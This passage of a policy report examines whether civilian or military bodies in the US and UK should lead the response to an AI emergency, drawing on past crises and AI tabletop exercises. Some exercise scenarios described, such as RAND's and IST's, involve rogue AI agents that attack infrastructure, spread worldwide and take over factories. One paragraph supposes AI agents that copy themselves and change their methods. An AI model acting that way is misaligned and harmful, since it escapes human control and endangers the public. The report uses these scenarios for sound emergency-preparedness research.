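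As another safeguard, the order could name the faulty version of a model, give reasons and end once the developer has fixed the problem. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer knows the threshold in advance. Kessler doubted that more regulation would improve national security. Publishing details of a weakness could help attackers, so officials could show those details to a judge or a committee in private and publish the rest.

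## Civil or military leadership in an AI emergency

Civilian departments and regulators hold most of the legal powers over AI companies, but many of the people best able to trace a cyber attack work for the armed forces or signals intelligence agencies, which intercept communications and break into foreign networks. An AI emergency would mostly harm civilian bodies such as hospitals and banks, and it might be days before anyone knew whether there was an attacker. Britain and the United States both start from the rule that the military supports a civilian lead, which is hardest to apply when a hostile state may be responsible.

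### The American rule

In the United States, a civilian agency that needs military help sends the Pentagon a request for assistance. The commanders of Northern Command and Indo-Pacific Command can approve some requests themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The troops stay under military command but work on the civilian agency's priorities. The 2016 cyber directive likewise gives the Pentagon no lead role in an incident on civilian networks.

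The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal forces from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The Act would not normally stop military engineers from helping a willing hospital restore its servers. It would be much harder to justify having troops search a developer's offices or seize its computers.

Leading is also legally riskier for the military than helping. Under the tests in the National Constitution Center's *Explaining the two historical acts in the National Guard controversy*, the military's role must not "pervade the activities of the civilian officials". Military analysts who answered the FBI's questions about a model's logs would probably be within the law, but a general who told FBI agents which evidence to collect first might not be.

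The Act has exceptions. The *Code of Federal Regulations* allows troops to take part in a search or seizure if their main purpose is military or concerns foreign affairs, even if civilians also benefit, as long as that purpose isn't a pretext. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, could therefore argue that it may remove a foreign state's AI agent from a power network that supplies a naval base, even though the nearby town would also benefit.

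The Insurrection Act is another exception, but it covers rebellion and serious obstruction of the law, so it would apply to an AI failure only if something like rioting followed. Presidents have also long claimed an inherent power to protect federal property, staff and functions, as the law professor Vladeck explains in *The Posse Comitatus Act Meets the President's "Protective Power"*. The limits of that power are unclear. Lawyers at an event described in Brookings' *Domestic deployments after Trump v. Illinois* thought the administration had stretched the word "function" well beyond its established meaning.

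In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois. According to Lawfare's account of the ruling, the law he had relied on is not an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878. Stanford Law School's *Redefining Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) warns that the decision may push presidents towards the Insurrection Act and regular troops. Governors can still call out their own Guard members, including cyber specialists, because the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to troops under state command.

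### Cyber Command and the National Security Agency

One general, Joshua Rudd, heads both Cyber Command and the NSA. The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and oversees the security of the government's most sensitive systems.

If the military led, these two bodies would be the obvious candidates, but Rudd did not ask for the job when he described their work to the Senate. His *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) calls defending the military's own networks the command's "supported mission", the military term for a task in which others help the command. On civilian networks, Cyber Command shares what it knows with the FBI and CISA. Katherine Sutton, who runs the Pentagon's cyber policy, told the House that month that hostile states were already using AI in cyber operations and that the Pentagon was writing a new cyber strategy (*Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*,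 2026). She named no military lead for an AI failure in civilian systems.

The NSA has a better claim in one respect, because it decides which AI models count as "covered" under the president's June order and may have studied a model before its release. But the agency is changing. Former director Paul Nakasone thinks it probably needs an AI-focused overhaul, though he warned that this depends on good execution and on a workforce facing many retirements (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). The NSA also had its own outage in November.

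A government that decided to use the military would still have to decide which part of it to use. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Pentagon documents disagreed about who would take charge of helping civilians in a cyber incident. A 2011 command plan named Northern Command and Pacific Command, while a 2010 agreement with Homeland Security named Cyber Command, according to Nextgov's *How should the Pentagon confront civil cyber emergencies?* (2016). The conflict is a decade old, and military lawyers now treat support in cyber incidents as its own category, but it shows that disagreement about who leads can also arise within a single department.

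### Military aid in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Doctrine Publication 02, UK Operations* (2022) sets out when the armed forces may provide what is called military aid to the civil authorities. The need and the task must be clear, and officials must have ruled out other sources of help, such as private companies. The civil authority must also lack the capability, or be unable to get enough of it in time.

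A defence minister normally has to approve each request for military help. A hospital would also need a health minister's approval, and under NHS England's *Guidance for the NHS in England on requesting military aid*, the help is not guaranteed and may cost money. If lives are in immediate danger, the local commander can act first and report afterwards. This is useful for a visible danger such as a flood, but it would help less with a faulty AI model because few local units would know how to examine one.

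Requests for cyber help follow a different route, through the National Cyber Security Centre to the Ministry of Defence. The UK Government's *Headquarters Standing Joint Command (UK)*, the web page of the headquarters that runs military aid, includes disruption to national infrastructure in its types of support but omits cyber help. A hospital manager who found that page first might well contact the wrong office.

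The armed forces can provide specialists without taking over. UK Defence Journal's *UK details anti drone unit support for police events* reports that a Royal Air Force anti-drone unit answered 13 requests between 2022 and September 2025, several of them from police forces. During the pandemic, military analysts compared local data to predict where outbreaks would grow, and their headquarters sent testing teams there. A military team that could trace a fault across several hospitals would be just as useful, and the health ministry could stay in charge.

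### An intelligence agency with a public front door

The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ is a civilian body that answers to the Foreign Secretary, whereas the NSA is part of the US Department of Defense. British ministers can therefore call on most of their best cyber specialists without asking the armed forces.

The centre publishes advice and helps organisations that have suffered an attack. Because it is part of GCHQ, its staff can see secret intelligence about an attacker and turn some of it into plain instructions for an organisation such as a hospital. The same link may make companies wary of sharing information. An American developer, for example, might hesitate to send its customers' logs to an organisation whose parent agency collects foreign intelligence.

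The centre also has no general power to give orders to private companies. It would be a strong adviser to whichever department led, but it would depend on that department to keep hospitals staffed and on a regulator to deal with a developer that refused to help.

### Leads that depend on the cause

In the UK government's list of lead departments, the lead for some emergencies depends on whether someone caused them deliberately. A malicious cause adds the Ministry of Defence as a lead in only one entry, the loss of satellite services. DSIT, the former technology department, leads if the loss is accidental but shares the lead with the Ministry if it is malicious, probably because the armed forces rely on satellites and have specialists who watch for threats to them.

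The table compares this with other entries. The Home Office's role after an attack on a defence nuclear site comes from both the list and the military doctrine.

| Emergency | Lead after an accident | Lead after a malicious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of satellite services | DSIT | DSIT and Ministry of Defence |
| Disrupted air and sea transport | Transport | Transport and Home Office |
| Nuclear release from a defence site | Ministry of Defence | Home Office |
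| Disrupted financial services | Treasury | Treasury |
| Disrupted hospitals in England | Health | Health |

Malicious intent can increase or reduce the military's role in an emergency. It brings the Ministry of Defence into the response to a satellite emergency, but means the ministry no longer leads the response to a nuclear one.

### An accident that becomes an attack on the third day

Suppose a satellite company uses an AI model to schedule transmissions, and a group of English hospitals uses the same model to book patients. On Monday both systems go wrong after an update. Everyone assumes the update is faulty, so civilian departments lead. On Tuesday engineers restore last week's version and wipe the affected servers. On Wednesday the developer finds that somebody used a stolen password to alter the update, and intelligence officials suspect a foreign state.

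The health ministry keeps its lead, but the Ministry of Defence now shares responsibility for the satellites. Defence officials have missed two days and need a briefing while the problem continues. The list doesn't specify which of the two departments makes the final decision, or how strong the evidence of an attack must be before the lead changes. The Cabinet Office would presumably have to settle both questions.

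The discovery also changes the response. Tuesday's repair made sense when the failure looked like an accident, but it may have destroyed evidence. If the intruder still has the password, the restored version is not safe either. Hospital managers will want to know exactly what to look for, while intelligence officials may want to hide how much they know.

The United States would not need to transfer the response to the military. CISA would keep helping the victims, the FBI would start looking for the attacker, and Cyber Command could act against the attacker's servers abroad. This three-way split works badly for a pure accident but is an advantage here, provided the agencies formed a coordination group on Monday. If they had treated the problem as an ordinary software fault, the FBI would arrive on Wednesday and find the same empty servers.

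The diagnosis could also change back. At least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, and the causes included a software bug unnoticed since July, according to The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026). A government that had put a general in charge at the first suspicion of an attack might have had to reverse that decision within days.

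It would be safer to keep the same civilian lead throughout and expand the military's role as the evidence warrants. Investigators should join on the first day, and engineers should copy the logs before they wipe anything. Copying the logs could delay the repair by an hour or two, so a hospital with patients in immediate danger would need permission to skip that step.

### What a military lead would offer

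Supporters of a military lead can point to the military's resources. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command asked for $138 million for AI in cyber operations for fiscal year 2027, up from $5 million the year before. CISA, the main civilian alternative, has meanwhile lost a third of its staff.

But the command has little spare capacity. Rudd told the Senate that the command's forces were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* warned that war duties could limit its defence of infrastructure at home. British doctrine has the same weakness, because military aid normally comes from spare capacity and the same emergency may strain the armed forces. Civilian agencies have some reach of their own. Each of the FBI's 56 field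 offices has at least one cyber unit, according to MeriTalk.

Speed is a better argument. Rudd said that commanding both organisations let him make decisions "at the speed of war". Joint command should help when the NSA spots an intruder and Cyber Command has to stop him. It would not help a hospital decide which operations to postpone, and it gives Rudd no legal power to make a developer withdraw a model. Relying on one person is also risky, since the joint post had no permanent holder for nearly a year before he took over.

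The military can also do things that no civilian agency can, such as disabling an attacker's servers in another country. Cyber Command's teams have experience working on other people's networks. In 2025 they carried out more than two dozen missions to hunt for intruders at the invitation of foreign partners. These are good reasons to involve the command early in a suspected state attack, but weaker reasons to put it in charge of the whole response, because it can pursue the attacker while CISA or a health ministry looks after the victims.

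### Secrecy, escalation and accountability

Secrecy helps a government protect its sources and surprise an attacker, but the people who run a hospital's computers rarely have security clearance. If a military lead classified the fact that an intruder had altered the model, hospital staff might unknowingly reinstall the altered version.

Supporters could reply that officials can share the warning without revealing its source. Cyber Command already exchanges information with more than 100 companies through a voluntary programme. That helps, but the United States has about 6,000 hospitals, and most would need to hear from someone they already know. A civilian lead could ask for a short unclassified instruction, such as the number of the bad version, and pass it on within minutes.

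A military lead might also make escalation more likely. The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises not to "confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm", as *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026) reported. That threat may deter some attackers, but it also makes it more dangerous to mistake an accident for an attack. Political leaders would make the final decision to use force whoever led the response, and a civilian agency could also get the cause wrong. But the lead agency usually gives the first briefings, and an organisation that routinely watches foreign attackers may be quicker to suspect that one is responsible.

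The objection about democratic accountability is stronger in the United States than in Britain. At Rudd's confirmation hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked him to affirm that the NSA would not use its abilities to spy on Americans, according to Nextgov's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing* (2026). A military-led response could require the logs of a chatbot that millions of Americans use, which would include private conversations. In Britain, a defence minister would answer to Parliament for the armed forces' part, just as a health minister would for the hospitals.

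Clear rules could reduce this danger. Samuel (2026), in *Transforming in Contact*, proposes that agencies list in advance who has legal authority, who leads and how to escalate a decision. He also proposes that a named civilian approve any action with serious consequences. This would make it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards, though an official with two minutes to approve a technical request may trust the officer who sent it.

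Military responders can't learn how civilian systems work from rules. A military engineer may understand the model perfectly but not know that a clinic's booking system also prints the labels for its blood samples. Some experts would strengthen the civilian side instead. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that recommends making CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres.

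### Attacks short of war

Under British doctrine, the Ministry of Defence leads against an external military threat and supports other departments in a domestic emergency. An attack by a foreign state's AI agents on English hospitals would be both. The health ministry would lead under the published list, but if the attack were the start of a war, defence ministers would have a good argument for taking over.

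Mason expects hostile states to use methods short of open fighting before any war, so Britain may never have a clear final period of peace in which to switch to wartime arrangements. The government gave up its War Book in 2004 and is now writing a new one, which could specify who decides that an attack has become a military matter and who then looks after the hospitals.

Mason expects officials to write the plan in secret, so the hospitals and AI companies that would have to follow it may not see it in advance. The planners of the 1939 War Book assumed that people who had never worked with it could put it into operation, but a Home Office official who helped prepare it wrote that this assumption was wrong.

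## Past crises in which agencies disputed the lead

The Home Office official's warning about the 1939 War Book also applies to several recent crises. Governments usually had a plan that named a lead, but the people who had to use it had not practised it, or a second body also had a claim to lead. Official inquiries and audits of five crises give some idea of how much harm this did.

### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

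Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and killed more than 1,300 people. The federal government had introduced a new National Response Plan only four months earlier. The plan moved the federal lead from FEMA to the Department of Homeland Security and added a "principal federal official" alongside the existing federal coordinating officer. The new official was supposed to coordinate the whole federal effort but could not give orders to the coordinating officer, who had legal powers over disaster aid.

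Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff gave the new post to FEMA director Michael Brown the day after landfall. House investigators thought he should have filled it by 27 August, when forecasters expected a severe hurricane to hit New Orleans. According to WUNC's *Fragmented Government Slowed Katrina Response* (2006), GAO found that failing to name a single official to lead the federal response made matters worse. Coast Guard Vice Admiral Thad Allen replaced Brown on 9 September and later also took the coordinating officer's job, which ended the overlap.

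The president and Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, disagreed over who should command the troops. *Military Operations*, a chapter of the Senate's inquiry, explains that a governor can command the National Guard at state or federal expense, or the president can take control of it. Active-duty troops always answer to the president. On 2 September the White House asked Blanco to accept one officer to command both forces, who would answer to her for the Guard and to the president for the active-duty troops. She refused the next day, and the two forces worked in the same flooded city under separate generals.

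Deciding earlier who led would not have solved everything. According to the House inquiry's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, the storm surge in Mississippi destroyed government buildings, which made it very hard for local officials to set up any command. Alabama's counties, which the storm hit less hard, kept their emergency centres and had the fewest problems. Wrecked offices and dead telephones therefore caused some of what looked like confusion about authority.

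The Washington Times (2006) reported that the White House's own review made 125 recommendations. In 2006 Congress made FEMA's administrator responsible for leading the national response to disasters. Blanco had refused a shared commander, but Congress later made this the usual arrangement when the Guard and active-duty troops respond together.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The BP oil spill is a good test of naming a lead in advance, because the law had already named one. Under the National Contingency Plan, a Coast Guard officer chosen beforehand directs the response to any spill in coastal waters and has the final say if others disagree. The company responsible for the spill must pay for the cleanup and help carry it out.

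The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010 and sank two days later. Coast Guard officers took charge immediately, but the government did not declare a "spill of national significance" until 29 April. Admiral Allen, by then head of the Coast Guard, became national incident commander the next day. The government had never used either designation before.

*Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, attributes the delay partly to optimism. Responders expected BP to get the well under control. BP first estimated that 1,000 barrels a day were leaking, and that figure stood until 28 April, when government scientists raised it to 5,000. The true average was over 50,000. Responders insisted they had prepared for the worst case anyway, but the commission's staff thought the government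 might have brought in a national commander sooner if it had had a better estimate. An AI developer's first estimate of the damage could mislead a government in the same way.

BP also had much of the equipment and expertise. The well was 5,000 feet down, where only remotely operated vehicles could reach it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), which Allen wrote, records that he issued 17 directives to BP, but that BP and its contractors carried out many of the actions without direct government supervision. The first area command post was in a BP training centre, which would not have helped convince the public that the government was in charge.

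Some state and local officials never accepted the arrangement. They were used to the disaster system, in which states direct the response and the federal government supports them. Allen complained that they "balked at federal authority" and called the result the "political and social nullification" of the plan. By 27 May, polls showed that 60 per cent of adults thought the government was responding badly, and President Obama promised to triple the people and resources in the response. Coast Guard officers believed they were already sending everything they had. They tripled the numbers as instructed, and the national staff felt obliged to buy every skimmer they could find, although crews reported having enough.

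Allen's legal position was weaker than his title suggested. When he stepped down as head of the Coast Guard on 25 May, he lost the powers of that office. The Secretary of Homeland Security authorized him to direct the clean-up but not to issue certain administrative orders. The Secretary was also the principal federal official for domestic incidents under the 2003 White House directive, so the country had two overlapping national leads.

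Allen asked the government to choose one national lead, give the post the necessary powers and invite elected officials to exercises. He thought the basic plan was sound. Although he was judging his own command, his view had merit because the law was clear about who led. Most of the officials who objected either did not know the law well or disliked it.

### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks computers and demands payment. On 12 May 2017 it spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services.

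The health department had a plan assigning roles in a cyber attack but had not tested it with local organisations. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it was "not immediately clear who should lead". The department led on cyber security and NHS England, which oversaw health services, led on major incidents affecting patients, so the choice of lead depended on which kind of event the attack was.

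Trusts began reporting problems in the late morning. NHS England's emergency team first heard of them at 1:06 pm and declared a major incident at 4 pm. Officials did not decide that NHS England would lead until 6:45 pm, more than five and a half hours after the team first heard.

In the meantime, staff called NHS England, the police or NHS Digital, which ran national health computer systems. Several bodies sent advice, but many trusts could not receive it because they had lost access to email or switched it off. Some staff used WhatsApp instead, which apparently worked well.

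The auditors found some evidence that the delay caused disruption. Of the 80 trusts, 46 had disruption without reporting an infection. Some of them had shut down systems on their own initiative because central advice had not arrived in time. Others could not reach records they shared with infected trusts, so the unclear lead explains only part of the disruption at the 46 trusts. Some of the shutdowns may also have prevented infections.

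Trusts reported no harm to patients, but the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption could have been much worse, but that evening a security researcher outside government activated a "kill switch" in the ransomware, which stopped it from locking more computers. Deciding earlier who would lead would probably have helped less than the kill switch did, and less than installing Microsoft's March update would have. NHS Digital had twice told trusts to install the update but had no power to make them.

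The NHS promised a new response plan with clear roles. But in April 2018 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that officials had still not agreed how to apply the lessons of WannaCry, according to WiredGov's *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack*.

### The American Covid-19 handover, 2020

The United States changed the leadership of its Covid-19 response several times in 50 days. Its plans, including a version adapted for the new virus in March 2020, named the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as the lead. But separate laws give HHS the lead in public health emergencies and FEMA the job of coordinating disaster response.

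*FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022) describes how the lead passed from HHS to FEMA in early 2020. On 29 January President Trump announced a White House task force under the health secretary, and on 26 February he put Vice President Pence in charge of the whole response. On 13 March he declared a national emergency and confirmed HHS as the lead agency. Five days later he and Pence told FEMA's administrator that FEMA would lead, and they informed the governors by video the next day.

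In interviews for FEMA's *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021), senior officials said the lines of authority were clear, but their staff said they were unsure about roles and who made decisions. Some staff had not heard the later news and were still relying on the announcement of 13 March. HHS's eight task forces moved into FEMA's coordination centre but did not fit its structure, so two sets of teams worked in parallel. Four senior officials from the two agencies formed a group to make joint decisions, but staff often did not know which decisions to send to it.

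Emails and interviews obtained by BuzzFeed News indicate that FEMA officials had wanted HHS to lead. The dispute was therefore closer to a volunteer's dilemma, in which each party would prefer that another step forward, than to a fight for control.

Switching the lead from HHS to FEMA may have been right. FEMA had experience of moving supplies, and HHS would have struggled with a crisis that soon affected every state. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry similarly thought the British health ministry was badly placed to lead. California's emergency director told Congress that FEMA had done its best, given how late it took over. A congresswoman also complained that FEMA was appointed more than six weeks after the task force began. There would have been too few masks and tests whichever agency led.

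HHS took back oversight of the task forces in June 2020, and GAO asked the two agencies to write down who would now manage medical supplies. A longer dispute began earlier, between January and March 2020, when parts of HHS helped bring home about 1,100 people from Wuhan and a cruise ship in Japan. They disagreed about who was in charge and whether the operation was an evacuation or a repatriation, and these disagreements led to safety lapses, according to The Hill's *Watchdog report faults chaotic and unsafe response to early pandemic overseas evacuations*. As of January 2026, GAO still lacked proof that all three HHS bodies involved agreed on their roles.

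### The CrowdStrike outage, 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals, shops and emergency services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024). Police in Phoenix lost their computerised dispatch system for emergency calls.

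The American plan for cyber incidents splits the lead between three sets of agencies, one of which pursues the attacker, but the 2024 CrowdStrike outage had no attacker. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Department of Homeland Security worked with CrowdStrike and Microsoft while White House staff collected updates from each sector. CISA's *JCDC's Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes online sessions with more than 1,000 federal representatives, at which the agency passed on repair instructions and discussed whether criminals might exploit the outage. The Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage* reports that state and local governments had a separate emergency call with CrowdStrike's chief technology officer on the day of the outage.

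Neither organisation mentions a dispute over who led. Both were describing their own work, so they had little reason to dwell on confusion, but the way the fault was fixed better explains the apparent calm. CrowdStrike found the fault and withdrew the update in about 80 minutes, then published repair instructions. Customers' own staff often had to carry out the repair one computer at a time, and a lead agency could have done little to speed that up.

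The outage was still expensive, with one estimate putting repairs at $700 million. The published changes were mostly at CrowdStrike, which told Congress it was adding controls and bringing in outside reviewers, MeriTalk reported. Members of Congress also worried about the effect on government networks, including CISA's, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). An agency that expects to lead in an AI emergency could likewise be running its own systems on the faulty model.

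### How the five crises compare

The entries in this table are judgements based on the accounts above.

| Crisis | Cause | Lead | Legal power | Reliance on a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina | Known | Named late, with overlapping officers | Split between president and governors | Low |
| Deepwater Horizon | Known, but not the size of the leak | Named in advance by law | Strong | Very high |
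| WannaCry | Unclear for hours | Named on paper, unclear on the day | Weak over local trusts' computers | Moderate |
| Covid-19 | Known, but a new virus | Named, then changed | Split between two agencies | High for supplies |
| CrowdStrike | Known within hours | No single lead | Little over the company | Very high |

WannaCry is the only one of these crises in which uncertainty about the event clearly delayed the choice of a lead. In the Katrina and Covid-19 responses, officials knew roughly what they were facing and still had trouble over who should lead. Better detection of AI failures would therefore help, but it would not prevent arguments between bodies that both have a legal claim to lead.

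An AI emergency could easily combine the worst features of several of these crises. As with WannaCry, hospitals might not know what had gone wrong or whom to call. As with Covid-19, the harm could spread across sectors and involve agencies with overlapping powers. The government would depend on the developer at least as much as it depended on BP, but would probably lack the Coast Guard's clear authority to give the company orders. That is the most worrying difference, because Allen struggled to convince people that he was in charge even with that authority.

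An AI emergency in the United States could trigger the cyber and disaster systems together. Allen's report warned of a similar overlap. If severe weather during the spill had led to a disaster declaration, the federally led oil plan and the state-led disaster plan would both have applied, and nobody had tested that combination on such a scale.

### Where the comparison fails

Software can spread and change much faster than most of these hazards. The oil leaked for nearly three months, which gave the government time to recover from a slow start. Going nine or ten days without a national commander would be far more serious if thousands of products received a bad update on the same morning. An AI agent that could copy itself or change its methods might also make a plan outdated before the agencies agreed on it.

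Some AI failures, however, could be much easier to end. A developer that runs its model on its own servers may be able to restore last week's version in minutes, without visiting every customer's computer as CrowdStrike's repair often required. The emergency might then be over before a formal lead could do much, and the remaining work would be to find the patients and customers harmed by the bad answers.

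In an AI emergency, the developer may be the only organisation able to fix the model. During the Deepwater Horizon spill, other oil companies understood deep wells, and government scientists could check some of BP's claims. The researcher who stopped WannaCry could study a copy of the ransomware without anyone's permission. Outsiders usually can't study a model this way if the developer keeps its weights private, so a government might need the company's cooperation even to learn what was wrong.

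### How far to trust the inquiries

Official inquiries mostly study failures. If it is unclear which of two agencies leads but the response goes well, probably no hearing or audit follows. A reader of inquiry reports could easily conclude that an unclear lead usually causes disaster, when it may often do little harm.

The West Nile virus outbreak may be a case in which agencies' powers overlapped without a dispute. In 2000 the president declared emergencies in New York and New Jersey under the disaster law, as he would for a storm, but the CDC, a health agency, led the response. The same overlap of laws caused trouble in 2020, yet Lee and colleagues mention no quarrel over it in 2000. The outbreak was small and within the CDC's expertise, so neither agency had much reason to want FEMA to take over. Overlapping powers may do the most damage when an emergency is too large for the agency that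 would normally handle it.

Hindsight also makes the right lead for WannaCry look obvious. The attack is now known to have disrupted hospitals across England, and no patient data appears to have been stolen. At lunchtime on 12 May, officials had scattered reports of locked computers and could reasonably have treated them as a matter for the department's cyber staff.

There is also no control case to show how the Katrina response would have gone with Allen in charge from the first day. The response is widely thought to have improved after he took over, but by then more troops and supplies had arrived and the evacuation of New Orleans was largely complete. Comparing places within one disaster isn't much more reliable, since Alabama's officials had a working command but also faced a milder storm.

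## Exercises that rehearse an AI emergency

An exercise can compare different leads by running the same emergency with several groups and changing who is in charge each time. A real crisis happens only once, so it doesn't allow this comparison. Organisers of AI exercises have made little use of this method. In the best-documented exercise, the players had a designated chair from the start. Another left agencies to organise themselves, and most stuck to their own jobs.

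### How a tabletop exercise works

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes a tabletop exercise as one in which the organisers give every team the same prompts, and each team works out its own response within a time limit and reports back. The format doesn't require a simulated computer network, so lawyers, press officers and ministers can take part as well as engineers. That makes it suitable for testing who has authority.

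An exercise's scenario heavily affects what it can reveal. If the opening briefing blames foreign hackers, players will naturally turn to the security agencies. Members of Congress faced that kind of scenario in July 2026, when they weighed responses to Chinese cyberattacks, some AI-enabled, in a simulated crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The opening was less certain in *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Players got ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, and signs of foreign interference appeared as the scenario developed.

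The choice of players matters too, because a room full of cyber specialists is unlikely to argue that the health ministry should lead. Sometimes the players' organisations help write the scenario. According to Public Safety Canada's *Cyber-Physical Capstone Exercise After-Action Report*, they did so for a large Canadian cyber exercise to make the scenario credible and suited to their own objectives. An organisation that helps write the scenario may leave out the question it expects to fail.

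The organisers of an exercise can appoint a lead agency or make the players decide which agency leads. Appointing one saves time, but the exercise then tests only how well that agency copes, and it can't show whether the other agencies would accept its lead in a real emergency.

### Learning whom to call

On 13 June 2024, CISA ran the first federal exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours on a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) reports that participants thought such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, and that the session helped officials and companies learn whom to contact.

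CISA used what it learned to draft an AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes a second exercise, in which the agency tested the draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations. It published the playbook in January 2025.

CISA's public accounts of the exercises do not mention any disagreement over who was in charge, or how long the players took to settle that. The exercises were about sharing information and working with companies, so the question may never have come up. Knowing whom to call is still valuable, as WannaCry showed. But contacts go out of date, and some of the people who made contacts at these exercises have probably left in CISA's staff cuts.

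### Exercises with the chair already filled

The research organisation RAND has run a much larger series of exercises. By October 2025 it had held 52 two-hour sessions on nine crisis scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven. Players need no preparation, so RAND can easily repeat a scenario with different people.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide, and are taking over factories.

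The report records no dispute over who led, but the exercise's design left little room for one. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor and ran the meeting, the players' imaginary staffs had already prepared options, and the group only had to advise the president. The notetakers could also easily have left out a brief argument about authority, because they were listening for the judgements players found difficult and the capabilities and plans they wanted.

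The players most wanted to know who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks, which they could not do while also treating China as the attacker. They also asked whether more attacks were coming, and whether the government could shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down everything.

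The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. A government could authorise a temporary lead to take a short list of such steps immediately.

Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One run had only one official among its 12 players. The report lists defence, foreign affairs, the Treasury, Commerce and intelligence among the departments RAND invited, but not Homeland Security or health. Somebody may have played the Homeland Security Secretary, but an analyst in that role has no budget or legal duties to protect, so they have less reason to object when another department takes over.

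RAND's pandemic scenario could have been a good test of leadership, because HHS and FEMA had trouble over which of them should lead in 2020. In ten runs, 119 participants faced the accidental release of an AI-generated virus while states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. The summary in another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) does not mention who led. It reports that participants' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI had transformed biological threats or only made existing ones worse. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

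### Is it a crisis yet?

RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila took a similar format to Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, described in Shamir, van Soest and colleagues' *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a rival released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the problem.

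The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they "spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding to it". The summary does not report how long this took or whether anyone disputed who should lead. But such a debate could delay the choice of a lead in a real emergency. In Britain, for example, the Cabinet Office takes on a larger role as an emergency becomes more serious, so officials who cannot agree on how serious it is may not know whether to hand over to it.

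The officials also had no independent assessment of the model's risks and had to rely on its developer's account. They did not know which critical systems were most exposed to attack, so they could not decide what to protect first.

The government had also invested in FlowGPT, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. A ministry that had paid for the model would be a poor choice to lead the response, even if it knew more about the company than anyone else in government.

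### Agencies left to coordinate themselves

A Malaysian exercise came closer to testing coordination. The Institute of Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, organised it with the US Embassy, probably in September 2025. Its report, *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector* (2026), describes three phases of a four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation. The players came from ministries, security agencies, regulators and businesses. In his opening speech, a rear admiral asked whether Malaysia's institutions knew who would make the first decision in a crisis triggered by AI.

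The exercise did not clearly show which agency should lead. Although the facilitators said at the start that agencies could coordinate, most players dealt only with their own agency's part of the problem. The report mentions no dispute over the lead, perhaps because the agencies hardly tried to act together. The National Security Council could settle matters at the top, but the agencies lacked the shared systems and joint procedures they needed to work together.

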